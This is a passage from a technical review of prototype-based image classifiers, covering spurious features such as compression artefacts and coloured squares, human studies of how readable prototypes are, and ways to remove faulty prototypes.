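In a 2021 test, Hoffmann and colleagues found that noise too faint for people to see could make ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach. In 2025, Baniecki and Biecek reported that a bird classifier kept 85.7% accuracy with prototypes taken from car images, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes look like the things they match, although an inspector would probably notice car images among the prototypes.

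### Birds in compressed photographs

JPEG compression shrinks an image file by discarding detail, which leaves faint distortions called artefacts. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues used it to plant a spurious feature in a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They chose 100 species at random, compressed all the photographs of those species at 20% quality and left the rest alone. A similar feature could arise by accident if the photographs of different classes came from different sources. The team then trained three ProtoPNets on the data, each with different convolutional layers.

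To test the networks, they took photographs of the compressed species that a network classified correctly in compressed form, and noted which prototype was most similar to each. Then they measured the uncompressed original's similarity to the same prototype. In the examples they published in 2021, the similarity dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost identical. The order of the prototypes changed too. For three photographs, they compared the 75 highest similarities with and without compression, and the top few prototypes generally didn't stay at the top. The network was therefore using different evidence for two versions that a person would call the same picture.

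Hoffmann and colleagues chose these examples because they showed the effect, and did not report the average drop in similarity. The accuracy figures from 2021 are stronger evidence.

| Convolutional layers | Trained and tested on ordinary photographs | Trained and tested with half the species compressed | Trained with half compressed, tested on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% |
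| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% |

The last two columns differ by 31 to 36 percentage points, but accuracy fell further on the species whose pictures were compressed. The two test sets contain the same pictures of the 100 species that were never compressed, so the whole drop comes from the other 100. If each half has about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on those other 100 fell by 63 to 72 points.

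An engineer who checked only the matching test set would have seen an improvement. The networks scored 2.6 to 4.7 points higher on it than networks trained and tested on ordinary photographs, probably because the artefacts narrowed the choice from 200 species to 100.

Looking at the prototypes wouldn't have helped much. For the compressed species, projection takes the prototypes from compressed photographs, so an inspector would see a bird's head matched with another head of the same species, both slightly degraded in the same way. The artefacts cover the whole photograph, so no box or map could single them out. To find the cause, the inspector would have to compare a compressed picture with its original, which they would only think to do if they already suspected compression.

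Hoffmann and colleagues consider this more serious in medical imaging, where people are worse at noticing that a match makes no sense.

They also tried a remedy in 2021, giving every training image a 50% chance of compression. Accuracy was then nearly the same on both test sets, at 74.6% to 76.6% with half the species compressed and 76.3% to 77.7% on ordinary photographs. The similarities became less erratic, although the problem didn't disappear. The remedy is easy to apply, but someone has to know which artefact to add.

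### Testing one property at a time

An inspector can find out more about a match by changing the picture. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, alter the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a photograph and measure how far its similarity to a prototype falls:

importance = similarity of the original − similarity of the altered picture

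To describe a prototype in general, they average this drop in similarity over all the training images, weighting each image by its original similarity. Suppose a change of hue lowers one image's similarity from 4 to 1 and another's from 1 to 0.8. The plain average of the drops is 1.6, but the weighted average is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0.2) / 5, or 2.44. The second image counts for less because it barely contained the feature.

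In 2020, this method corrected natural misreadings of two prototypes in a ProtoPNet trained on bird images. One prototype seemed to show webbed feet but depended mainly on their red hue. The other seemed to show a red eye, but hue mattered little, and the closest matches from other species had light and dark stripes around the eye.

The method could show that a prototype responds to a sticker's yellow colour rather than its square shape. Compression artefacts would be harder to identify. The texture test smooths the picture, which might remove some of the artefacts and lower the similarity, but the inspector would only learn that texture matters, which would seem reasonable for a photograph of feathers.

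### How many similarities settle a prediction

Even if every displayed match were easy to understand, the display might leave out other matches that affected the prediction. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask how many similarities must be fixed to guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the latent patches that provides this guarantee.

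The simplest version of the algorithm takes similarities from highest to lowest, the order in which ProtoPNet shows them. It fixes the highest one, so every other prototype may have any similarity between zero and that value. It then picks the values in this range that are worst for the predicted class. If that class still has the highest score, the explanation is complete. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes the next highest similarity and repeats the test.

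In the earlier example of a class B bird beside a coloured square, the network wrongly chose class A. The similarities were 2.40 for the square, 1.10 for the wing, 0.69 for the tail and 0.22 for the beak. Each prototype had a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other.

| Fixed similarities | Worst values for the rest | Score for A | Score for B | Is A certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 2.40 | Beak 0, wing 2.40, tail 2.40 | 0.00 | 3.60 | No |
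| Square 2.40, wing 1.10 | Beak 0, tail 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.00 | Yes |

The square misled the network, but the square alone doesn't determine the network's answer. The network would choose B for another picture that matched the square equally well but also had a clear wing and tail. Once the wing is fixed at 1.10, the tail can't exceed 1.10 either, and the network chooses A in every remaining case.

Real networks require holding far more than two similarities fixed. The table gives the average number in Soria and colleagues' 2025 tests of ProtoPNet, which started with ten prototypes per class.

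| Pictures | Prototypes at the start | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | None in the sample |
| Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Cats and dogs | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading, because the ten highest similarities rarely guarantee the answer. They are right if a reader takes those ten as the full reason. But an inspector doesn't necessarily have to study all 239 prototypes needed for the guarantee. A bird species has only ten prototypes, so at least 229 of the 239 belong to other species, and many of them help rule those species out. The calculation also lets all the remaining prototypes take the values least favorable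 to the answer at once, which may never happen in a real photograph. ProtoQuant's large loss of accuracy with ten prototypes per class is more direct evidence that short explanations omit something important.

A second version of the method fixes the similarity between a prototype and one latent patch, then uses geometry to limit what the patch's similarities to other prototypes can be. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. By ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to the second prototype is then between 0.03 and 0.06, so the algorithm can nearly ignore it. In 2025, correct predictions on the birds needed an average of 671 of the 98,000 prototype-patch pairs, while wrong predictions needed all of them.

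Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended the method to other prototype networks. When the method took the highest similarities first, it needed 314 similarities on the birds for a ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's few, non-negative weights help, but its advantage varies. On cats and dogs, the method needed 131 similarities for PIP-Net and 99 for ProtoPNet. A version of the method that starts from the prototypes with a weight for the predicted class reduced PIP-Net's number to 30.

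Wrong predictions tend to need longer explanations, so a long explanation could serve as a warning. This might not work for a backdoor, because an explanation is short when the winning class is far ahead, and a strong trigger can put the wrong class far ahead. A guarantee also doesn't explain why the patches matched. The networks trained on compressed bird images would have guaranteed explanations too, and those would consist of similarities that depend on compression.

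### Training on two versions of a picture

PIP-Net's training includes an alignment loss meant to bring the network's similarity closer to people's. The loss discourages the network from relying on whatever differs between two altered versions of the same picture.

To check the result, Nauta and colleagues took the ten closest patches for each bird prototype and measured how consistently they contained the same body part, which they call purity. In 2023, PIP-Net's purity on test photographs was 0.93 and ProtoPNet's was 0.46. But the two networks used different convolutional layers, and PIP-Net scored only 0.65 with the type ProtoPNet used, so more than half of the gap may have come from the layers. The PIP-Net version that reached 0.93 scored 0.60 after two-version training alone, before it had seen any class labels.

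High purity makes a compact, visible spurious feature easier to recognise. If ten patches all show a watermark, a ruler or a coloured sticker, an inspector can see what they share. This fits the medical results, where PIP-Net had separate prototypes for coloured patches and printed text. Some of its bird prototypes have low purity for a harmless reason, such as responding to anything bright blue or to tree leaves, and an inspector could recognise those too.

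Purity can't reveal that a prototype relies on compression, because ten heads from compressed photographs would count as perfectly pure. Adding compression to the alterations should make the network rely on it less, but would prevent the fault rather than expose it. Two-version training also leaves the network heavily dependent on colour. When Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024, *LucidPPN*) randomly changed the hues of the bird photographs, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%.

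### Separating colour from shape

LucidPPN, a network that Pach and colleagues proposed in 2024, processes colour separately. One branch receives a grey version of the photograph and learns shape and texture. The other receives a tiny colour version and processes each pixel on its own, so it can't recognise shapes. At each location, the network multiplies the two branches' similarity scores. If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the combined score is 0.18. An inspector sees grey patches beside a bar of colours and can tell whether the score was lowered by colour or by shape and texture.

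In a 2024 test, changing the hues of the images lowered LucidPPN's accuracy from 81.9% to 71.7%, a much smaller drop than PIP-Net's. The grey branch stayed at 80.3%, as expected, because the researchers kept the brightness of each pixel the same. Separating colour lowered accuracy somewhat on birds, where LucidPPN averaged 81.5% against PIP-Net's 84.3%, but LucidPPN did better on cars, with 91.6% against 88.2%. Colour didn't help on the cars because the same car model comes in many colours.

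People also found LucidPPN's explanations somewhat easier to use than PIP-Net's. In a 2024 study with 30 participants per network, participants guessed which of two classes the network had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, against 50% for random guessing. This task doesn't test whether people could spot a fault.

This design is best suited to spurious colours, such as the tint of one clinic's camera or the green of a lawn behind a dog. It can't separate shape, texture and contrast from one another, so the grey branch would still mix compression artefacts with feathers. LucidPPN also trains its prototypes to line up with parts of the object, so a watermark in the corner might never get a prototype. However, the method that finds the parts learns from class labels alone and could treat a very common mark as a part.

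### Showing several patches for one prototype

A single patch with a red throat, a grey head and a white breast doesn't tell an inspector which of the three matters. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, let each prototype cover a small region of feature space, a ball with a centre and a radius. They call the method ProtoConcepts. All the training patches inside the ball illustrate the prototype, and the network gives them all the same similarity:

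s = the smaller of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r + 1) / (r + ε))

Here d is the distance from the centre and r is the radius. With a radius of 0.5, the similarity can't exceed 1.10, so patches at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.4 both score 1.10. A patch at a squared distance of 1 lies outside the ball and scores 0.69. The inspector can therefore treat the patches inside the ball as interchangeable examples and look for what they share. Every patch on display comes from a real photograph, even though there is no projection step.

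A radius that is too small can leave many prototypes with no training patches inside, while one that is too large would take in patches with little in common. In 2023, a version of ProtoPool that started with a radius of 4.0 had only 61 prototypes that contained any patches, and its accuracy fell to 81.5% after the researchers removed the empty ones. A version that started at 4.5 kept 188 prototypes and reached 85.2%.

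Ma and colleagues give the example of the male ruby-throated hummingbird, which has a red throat. ProtoPNet's single patch suggested that the network had learned this well-known mark. The several patches from ProtoConcepts showed red or grey throats, which suggested that the prototype covered the grey head and the way it meets the body. In a 2023 study of the same kind as LucidPPN's, people guessed the network's choice correctly 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet. Both networks classified the birds about equally accurately.

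Looking at several patches for a prototype is most useful when the spurious feature stays the same while its surroundings change. If the patches show a watermark over grass, sand and a horse's leg, the watermark is the obvious common element. But if the watermark always appears on grass, extra patches won't reveal whether the network uses the watermark or the grass, and someone has to edit the pictures to find out.

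## How well people judge prototypes

People can often work out which class a prototype network chose, but they are much worse at telling its correct answers from its mistakes, and they don't see most of its matches as similar. These findings come from studies of how clear prototypes are, so they are weaker evidence on whether someone looking through a network's prototypes would notice a fault they hadn't been told about.

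### Believing wrong answers

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and ran 19 studies with 50 people in each. On average, participants knew little about machine learning. The researchers tested two kinds of heatmap and two kinds of prototype explanation. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a post hoc method, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture. The prototype explanations came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

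In the main comparison, all four methods explained classifications of birds. Kim and colleagues left out the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They also simplified the explanations after pilot studies. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matched regions but not most of the technical details, such as the weights. For ProtoTree, which can make up to ten decisions per picture, participants made only the last two themselves.

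In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they chose the correct prediction from four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the 2021 results for birds. The last column covers only pictures that the network classified correctly.

| Explanation | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Chose the correct one of four |
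|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Suppose a ProtoPNet classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly, and a person believes its predictions at the rates in the table. That person would accept about 59 of the correct predictions and 11 of the wrong ones. About 15% of the accepted predictions would be wrong, compared with 20% of all predictions. The person would reject 21 correct predictions and nine wrong ones.

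Kim and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an idea and overlook evidence against it. Here the idea is the network's prediction. Even when the prediction is wrong, ProtoPNet shows only prototypes of the predicted species, next to the parts of the picture that match them best. Most birds have similar parts, so a person can find some resemblance in many of the pairs. The distinction task reduces this bias by showing the evidence for four predictions at once.

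The evidence for confirmation bias is weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree. Participants' scores varied so much that ProtoPNet's 53.6% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, while ProtoTree's 62.8% shows a clearer tendency to believe the predictions. Some participants may also just have tended to say yes. A group that saw predictions without explanations would have helped measure this, but Kim and colleagues didn't include one because those participants would have had no relevant information.

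Confirmation bias could also affect someone looking through all of a network's prototypes. An inspector who sees a patch labelled "horse" may look for a horse in it and ignore the text in the corner. Having the inspector describe each patch before seeing its class might help prevent this.

The participants could follow a simple decision tree, so the tree wasn't what made ProtoTree hard for them to judge. In 2021, they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly, but did no better than chance at judging ProtoTree's predictions when asked to mark the first step they disagreed with. Their ratings of how similar the patches looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06, where 1 would be perfect correlation). Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation for ProtoPNet either, but their p-values imply only about ten data points, so the test could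 easily have missed a real correlation.

### Acceptable prototypes with poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for testing only two prototype networks on one dataset and for using finely graded ratings, which people may interpret differently. They also objected to its use of ProtoPNet's boxes, because a box can include part of a bird even when the highest activation is in the background. They instead outlined the area where activation was above 70%.

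The researchers compared six prototype networks on images of birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. They tested ProtoPNet; ProtoTree; ProtoPool; TesNet, which makes the prototypes of a class orthogonal; Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have parts that can shift position; and SPARROW, which discourages similar prototypes. They also included ACE, which extracts visual concepts from a dataset but doesn't classify images. The Mechanical Turk workers had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers excluded those who failed check questions.

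The workers did three tasks. First, they decided whether either, both or neither of two prototypes marked only "relevant and identifying" parts of the subject. Next, they looked at two matches, each pairing a prototype with a region of a new picture, and decided which of them showed similar things. Finally, they guessed the network's prediction from its ten most active prototypes. The table gives the 2023 results.

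| Method | Prototypes people accepted | Matches people accepted | Predictions people guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | Not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

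TesNet ranked first on both prototypes and matches, but people accepted even its matches less than half the time. The acceptance rates for matches may be somewhat low because people judged two matches side by side and could have rejected a passable one in favor of a better one. Still, they could always choose "both", and they accepted the best prototypes far more often than any method's matches.

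The high scores in the last column are weak evidence that workers understood the pictures. Each prototype came with a class number and a relative confidence, so a worker could often find the answer by seeing which number appeared most often near the top of the list. In HIVE, where participants had no species names to count, they chose the correct ProtoPNet prediction only 54.5% of the time in 2021.

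Davoodi and colleagues also used only pictures for which the ten most active prototypes reproduced the network's prediction. In 2023, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of ProtoPool's predictions on birds, and using 100 of its 202 prototypes raised this to 39%. ProtoPool was harder to follow because each of its prototypes belongs to several classes, so workers saw three class numbers for each one.

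The first question is the most relevant to someone looking for faults. In a 2023 study by Davoodi and colleagues, workers rejected about a third of ProtoPNet's prototypes, some of which pointed to the background. But the study didn't test whether the network relied on what they rejected. Some of the rejections may also have been false alarms, because the outlines came from activation maps.

### Requirements for readable prototypes

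Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, propose four requirements for prototypes that people can use to assess a network:

1. Each prototype shows something distinct that a person can recognise.
2. Different prototypes show different things.
3. A prototype still matches the same thing when it is larger, rotated or elsewhere in the picture.
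4. Each prototype is relevant to the task. A wheel is relevant to recognising a car, for example, but a pedestrian isn't.

ProtoPNet violated all four conditions in the researchers' 2022 examples. A prototype of a blackbird's neck matched eyes and beaks. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, showed its neck. When the researchers cropped a photograph of a grebe to its head, two of the three closest prototypes belonged to other species. In a simple artificial dataset of coloured shapes, all the prototypes for one class showed background, yet the network had high accuracy.

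The fourth requirement describes a sound network, but if a network relies on a watermark, an inspector needs a prototype that shows the watermark clearly, even though that prototype is irrelevant to the task. A network with an obvious bad prototype would be easier to inspect than one whose prototype pictures met all four requirements while the watermark still affected the underlying scores.

In 2022, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues asked 15 people to guess a class from its prototypes, choosing from ten everyday classes such as "ambulance" and "snowmobile". The participants guessed correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% of the time with ProtoTree's, many of which don't belong to the class in question. They also judged whether each prototype was useful for identifying its class, and unanimously said yes for only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's.

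Unanimity is a strict standard. If each of 15 people independently had a 90% chance of approving a prototype, all 15 would approve it only 21% of the time. The low figures are therefore compatible with most people finding most prototypes useful.

The guessing game can also reward spurious features. Several of ProtoPNet's snowmobile prototypes showed background, and a patch of snow can help someone choose between a snowmobile, a toaster and a grand piano. That person might well call the patch useful, although a network that relies on snow could fail on a snowmobile in a garage.

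### Judging a match is not finding a fault

A newer study, *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), asked 120 people about prototypes from three methods. The DisParQ method learns its prototypes without class labels and assigns each location in a picture to exactly one of them. The other two methods were PIP-Net and CFM, which names its visual concepts in words. Participants looked at the patches that best illustrated a prototype, then chose the matching region in a new picture from four options or "none of the above".

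Participants chose the region that the model had matched 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 52% for CFM, all well above the 25% expected from guessing among the four regions. On birds, DisParQ scored 65% and PIP-Net 64%. Participants also rated how consistently the patches showed the same thing. DisParQ did best overall, but all three methods got low ratings on a more varied collection of animals and objects.

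These results are encouraging for someone who wants to know what a prototype responds to, but a prototype that always responds to a watermark would also be easy to match and look very consistent. Pardyl and colleagues warn that visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations. The table shows how a person would probably answer these studies' questions if a horse prototype clearly showed a watermark.

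| Question | Likely answer | Would the answer reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the prototype and the matching region look alike? | Yes | No |
| Do all the patches show the same thing? | Yes | No |
| Which class will the network choose? | Horse | No |
| Does the patch show an identifying part of the animal? | No | Yes |
| Is the patch useful for identifying the class? | Probably no | Yes, unless the feature is a helpful clue like snow |

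Most recent studies still focus on resemblance. In *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototypes for an existing classifier, participants rated how similar the prototypes were to the input image and how well the prototypes fitted together. They also chose between an explanation based on the classes the image activated most strongly and one based on random classes. A classifier that relied on a watermark could do well on all three measures.

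### Instructions and expertise

Irrelevant features are easier to find for people who know to look for them. Davoodi and colleagues told workers what a good patch should contain. In their 2025 study, Enouen and Galhotra told six users to select spurious concepts. For PIP-Net, they showed the users the ten patches that activated each prototype most strongly. HIVE's participants, by contrast, judged predictions and had no reason to ask whether the network was using a watermark.

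Enouen and Galhotra measured the network's accuracy after the users' choices, not the share of spurious prototypes the users found. We therefore can't tell from the small gain in accuracy after removal how many they missed.

Instructions that warn people about spurious features can also cause false alarms. Someone who expects to find such features may reject a prototype that shows a harmless patch of sky or a legitimate but unfamiliar part of an animal. A study of how well people find faults would therefore need to count both missed faults and false alarms, and compare people who received a warning with people who didn't.

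The participants in the larger studies weren't experts. Kim and colleagues chose birds partly because most people can't identify the species, and Davoodi and colleagues required only that people know what a bird or a car is. Everyday knowledge is enough to judge prototypes of traffic signs, but not prototypes taken from X-rays.

Experts should find more faults in medical images, but they can also think of more reasons to accept a prototype, as with the hip X-rays. Kim and colleagues list the lack of domain experts as a limitation of HIVE, so its figures don't reliably predict how well a radiologist would judge prototypes.

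### Looking through 2,000 pictures

A ProtoPNet with 200 classes and ten prototypes per class has 2,000 prototypes for a person to check. Participants in Pardyl and colleagues' study typically took 8 minutes and 42 seconds to answer 42 questions, or about 12 seconds each. At that rate, a person would need almost seven hours for ProtoPNet's 2,000, an hour and 43 minutes for PIP-Net's 495, and 42 minutes for ProtoPool's 202. Opening the source photographs or comparing several matches for each prototype would take longer.

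Suppose exactly one of the 2,000 prototypes is bad, and let m be the chance that a person looks at it without noticing the fault. Someone who checks every prototype overlooks the bad one with probability m. If they have time for only n prototypes, chosen at random, the probability is

P(overlook) = 1 − (n / 2,000) · (1 − m)

None of the studies above measured m, so the table uses three assumed values.

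| Assumed miss rate, m | One person checks all 2,000 | One person checks 500 | Two people each check all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 77.5% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 82.5% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 25% |

Checking only a quarter of the prototypes is risky even for a careful inspector. A second person helps a lot if the two people's mistakes are independent, as the last column assumes. But if the picture shows a bird's throat while the network is responding to a coloured square, both will probably miss it. In that case m is close to 100%, and more inspectors won't help.

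The formula for someone who checks every prototype doesn't include the number of good ones, but that number matters in practice. People may become less careful after several hours, which would raise m. A longer list also produces more false alarms. If a person wrongly flags 5% of the 1,999 good prototypes, they will have about 100 false alarms. With m at 30%, there is a 70% chance that they also flagged the bad one. Somebody then has to test about 100 prototypes, for example by editing pictures, to find at most one fault.

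With two inspectors, testing every prototype that either one flags would reduce the chance of overlooking the fault to 9%, but nearly double the false alarms to about 195. Testing only those that both flag would cut the false alarms to about five, but raise the chance of overlooking the fault to 51%. These figures again assume independent mistakes.

A fault that appears in several prototypes is easier to discover. If the chance of missing a bad prototype, m, is 30%, the chance of missing all of three equally visible ones is 2.7%. The chance of missing at least one of the three is about 66%, so people who discover the fault will often not have found every prototype that shows it.

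Researchers can shorten the task by having a program choose which prototypes people see. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), 54 people helped split prototypes that mixed different things. Because the participants had limited time, the researchers showed them the prototypes whose patches differed most from one another. That makes sense for finding confusing prototypes, but it would be a poor way to find a watermark, since the patches that match a watermark prototype may all look alike.

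### Using a language model as the inspector

A language model could in principle check thousands of prototypes without the fatigue that affects people. Enouen and Galhotra tried this in 2025 with a different kind of network, Post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are words or short phrases such as "beach" and "hooked seabird beak". They asked a language model whether each concept was spurious, then retrained the network to rely less on those the model identified as spurious.

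The retrained network reached 58.3% accuracy on the worst group of a dataset of water birds and land birds with the language model's choices, compared with 51.9% with the six users' choices. On a second dataset, it reached 87.5% with the language model's choices and 89.3% with the users'. Results varied a lot between runs, so neither difference is good evidence that the language model or the users chose better.

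The language model had an easier task than a person inspecting prototypes. The word "beach" names the intended concept, whereas a patch of sand beside a bird's foot could stand for the sand, the foot or the boundary between them. Enouen and Galhotra used the language model only on the text concepts and left PIP-Net's pictures to people. A vision model could examine those pictures, but it would have the same problem as a person when a picture doesn't show what the network is responding to.

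## Removing a faulty prototype

Deleting a prototype removes its contribution to the class scores but does not change the convolutional layers. If those layers still respond to a watermark, other prototypes can keep using it, even if it doesn't appear in any of the images used to visualize them. Researchers have tried several other repairs, but few of their tests can show whether the network has stopped relying on the unwanted feature.

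### Deleting prototypes from a stop-sign network

In 2021, Gautam and colleagues tried deleting prototypes from a ProtoPNet that classified five types of traffic sign. Every stop sign in its training data was correctly labelled and had a yellow square on it, so the network could identify stop signs by the square alone. It recognised every test stop sign with a square, but only 6.5% of those without one.

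None of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly showed the square in the enlarged activation maps, although two seemed to include part of it. The researchers deleted the prototypes one at a time and in pairs, and accuracy on signs with a square fell only when they deleted at least one of those two. After deleting both, they refitted the last layer's weights for the remaining prototypes, using the same training data. The table shows the share of stop signs that the network classified correctly at each stage in 2021.

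| Test stop signs | Original network | Two prototypes deleted | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a yellow square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| Without a square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |

When the researchers refitted the last layer after the deletion, the classifier regained most of its accuracy on signs with a square but did not improve on signs without one. The eight remaining prototypes must therefore have responded to the square too, although deletion had seemed to work before the refitting.

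Similarities are never negative, so deleting the two prototypes could cause the rise from 6.5% to 38.2% on clean signs only if at least one of them had been adding more points to another class than to "stop". The rise doesn't mean that the network had learned more about stop signs.

In a second network from 2021, only half of the training stop signs had a square. Deleting two suspect prototypes left accuracy on stop signs with a square at 100%, before and after refitting. Gautam and colleagues took this as further evidence that deletion fails. But the original network also recognised 94.6% of stop signs without a square, so it might have scored close to 100% on those with one even if it had ignored the square. Putting squares on yield signs would have been a better test.

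The backdoored network from the same study has that kind of conflict, because its square trigger points to the wrong class. Deleting its one suspicious prototype had barely weakened the backdoor, and refitting undid most of that gain, lowering accuracy on stop signs with a square from 6.5% to 2.5% in 2021. Gautam and colleagues therefore turned to filtering the training images. Nauta and colleagues had more success switching off PIP-Net's prototypes for coloured patches, but they didn't refit the last layer, so the other prototypes' weights couldn't increase.

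### How refitting restores a fault

Suppose a yellow square raises an image's similarity to two prototypes by 2 each and to eight others by 0.5 each. If all ten have a weight of 1 for "stop", the square adds 8 points to the "stop" score. Deleting the first two prototypes cuts this to 4. If refitting then doubles the other eight weights, the square adds 8 points again, although none of the remaining prototype pictures shows it clearly. When every stop sign in the training data has a square, no training example counts against this.

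Bontempelli and colleagues found two more obstacles in 2023, using bird photographs with coloured squares. In one class, both prototypes had learned the square, so deleting them would have left the network nothing to identify that class with. When the researchers added a loss that pushes the prototypes of a class apart, one prototype still responded to the square and the other responded to nothing useful. The square was enough to classify the training pictures, so training did little to make the network learn anything else about that bird.

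Refitting the last layer can work much better on different data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that ordinary networks often learn the features of the object even when they seem to rely heavily on the background. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images in which object and background were unrelated, matched or beat more complex methods. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined one of those methods, group DRO, which trains a network to do well on the group of images it handles worst. It found that most of the benefit came from better weights in the last layer rather than better features.

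The last layer of an ordinary classifier receives the whole feature vector, while ProtoPNet's receives only the highest similarity to each prototype. Even if the latent patches contain the letters on a stop sign, the last layer cannot use them, whatever its weights, unless a prototype matches them. Refitting Gautam and colleagues' network on stop signs without squares would have shown whether the eight remaining prototypes contained anything useful.

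Even a successful refit may leave the fault in the hidden layers. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a strong spurious feature remained detectable in those layers after extended training, and that retraining the last layer helped by reducing the network's reliance on the feature. Later refitting such a network on the original data could bring that reliance back.

### Marking the relevant pixels

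Another approach is to train the network so that its prototypes avoid the fault. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, did this for mammograms, after an ordinary ProtoPNet scored well but used parts of the image with no medical relevance. The task was to classify the edge of a breast mass, for instance as smooth or spiky. A radiologist marked the relevant part of the edge on 30 images, and the researchers added a loss based on these marks:

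L_fine = Σ (activation outside the marked area, for prototypes of the image's class) + Σ (activation anywhere, for prototypes of other classes)

The radiologist only has to identify the part of the image that matters, not the spurious feature. Training with this loss also changes the convolutional layers, so it could in principle remove the fault from the features themselves.

However, the loss measures activation on the enlarged map, and a latent patch inside the marked area can contain information from outside it. The network could therefore achieve a low loss and still use a label in the corner. The loss also can't help with a spurious feature inside the marked area. In 2021, the network classified 83% of 78 test images correctly, and Barnett and colleagues saw no drop in accuracy compared with an ordinary network, but these results don't show what information the marked patches contained.

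### Forbidding a feature

Bontempelli and colleagues object that a mark on one image gives little information about the next, so people have to annotate many images. In their method, ProtoPDebug, people judge prototypes instead. For each prototype, a person sees the five or ten training images that activate it most strongly, with the matching regions highlighted. If a region shows a spurious feature, the program cuts it out, computes its feature vector and adds it to a list of forbidden patches. The person can forbid a patch for one class or for all classes, since snow, for example, may be a fair clue to "winter" but not to "wolf". The person can also add good regions to a list of valid patches.

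The program then trains the network further with two extra losses. For v classes, they are:

L_forget = (1/v) · Σ over classes (highest similarity between any prototype of the class and any patch forbidden for it)

L_remember = −(1/v) · Σ over classes (lowest similarity between any prototype of the class and any patch valid for it)

The total loss is the usual ProtoPNet loss plus λ_f · L_forget + λ_r · L_remember. After training with this loss, the person inspects the new prototypes and repeats the process until they find no more faults.

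For example, a network might have five classes, only one of which has a forbidden patch, a coloured square. If one of that class's prototypes is at a squared distance of 0.1 from the square, their similarity is 2.40. With λ_f at 100, the value used for the birds, this adds a penalty of 100 × 2.40 / 5 = 48 to the loss. Moving the prototype to a squared distance of 4 cuts the similarity to 0.22 and the penalty to about 4.5.

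The forgetting loss has an advantage over deletion because it applies to every prototype of the class. If someone notices the square in one prototype's picture, the loss also pushes away prototypes that respond to the square but whose pictures don't clearly show it. The loss still applies during later training, which discourages the network from learning the square again.

But the loss only moves prototypes away from the square's own feature vector. A square can also alter the features of the throat next to it, and a prototype that matches the altered throat may be far from anything on the forbidden list. Bontempelli and colleagues froze the pre-trained convolutional layers in their experiments so that training would mainly change the prototypes. Those layers therefore responded to the square as before.

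Projection was also switched off because it tended to move prototypes closer to the spurious features. Without projection, the prototype images are a less reliable guide for the next inspection.

### Squares, backgrounds and chest X-rays

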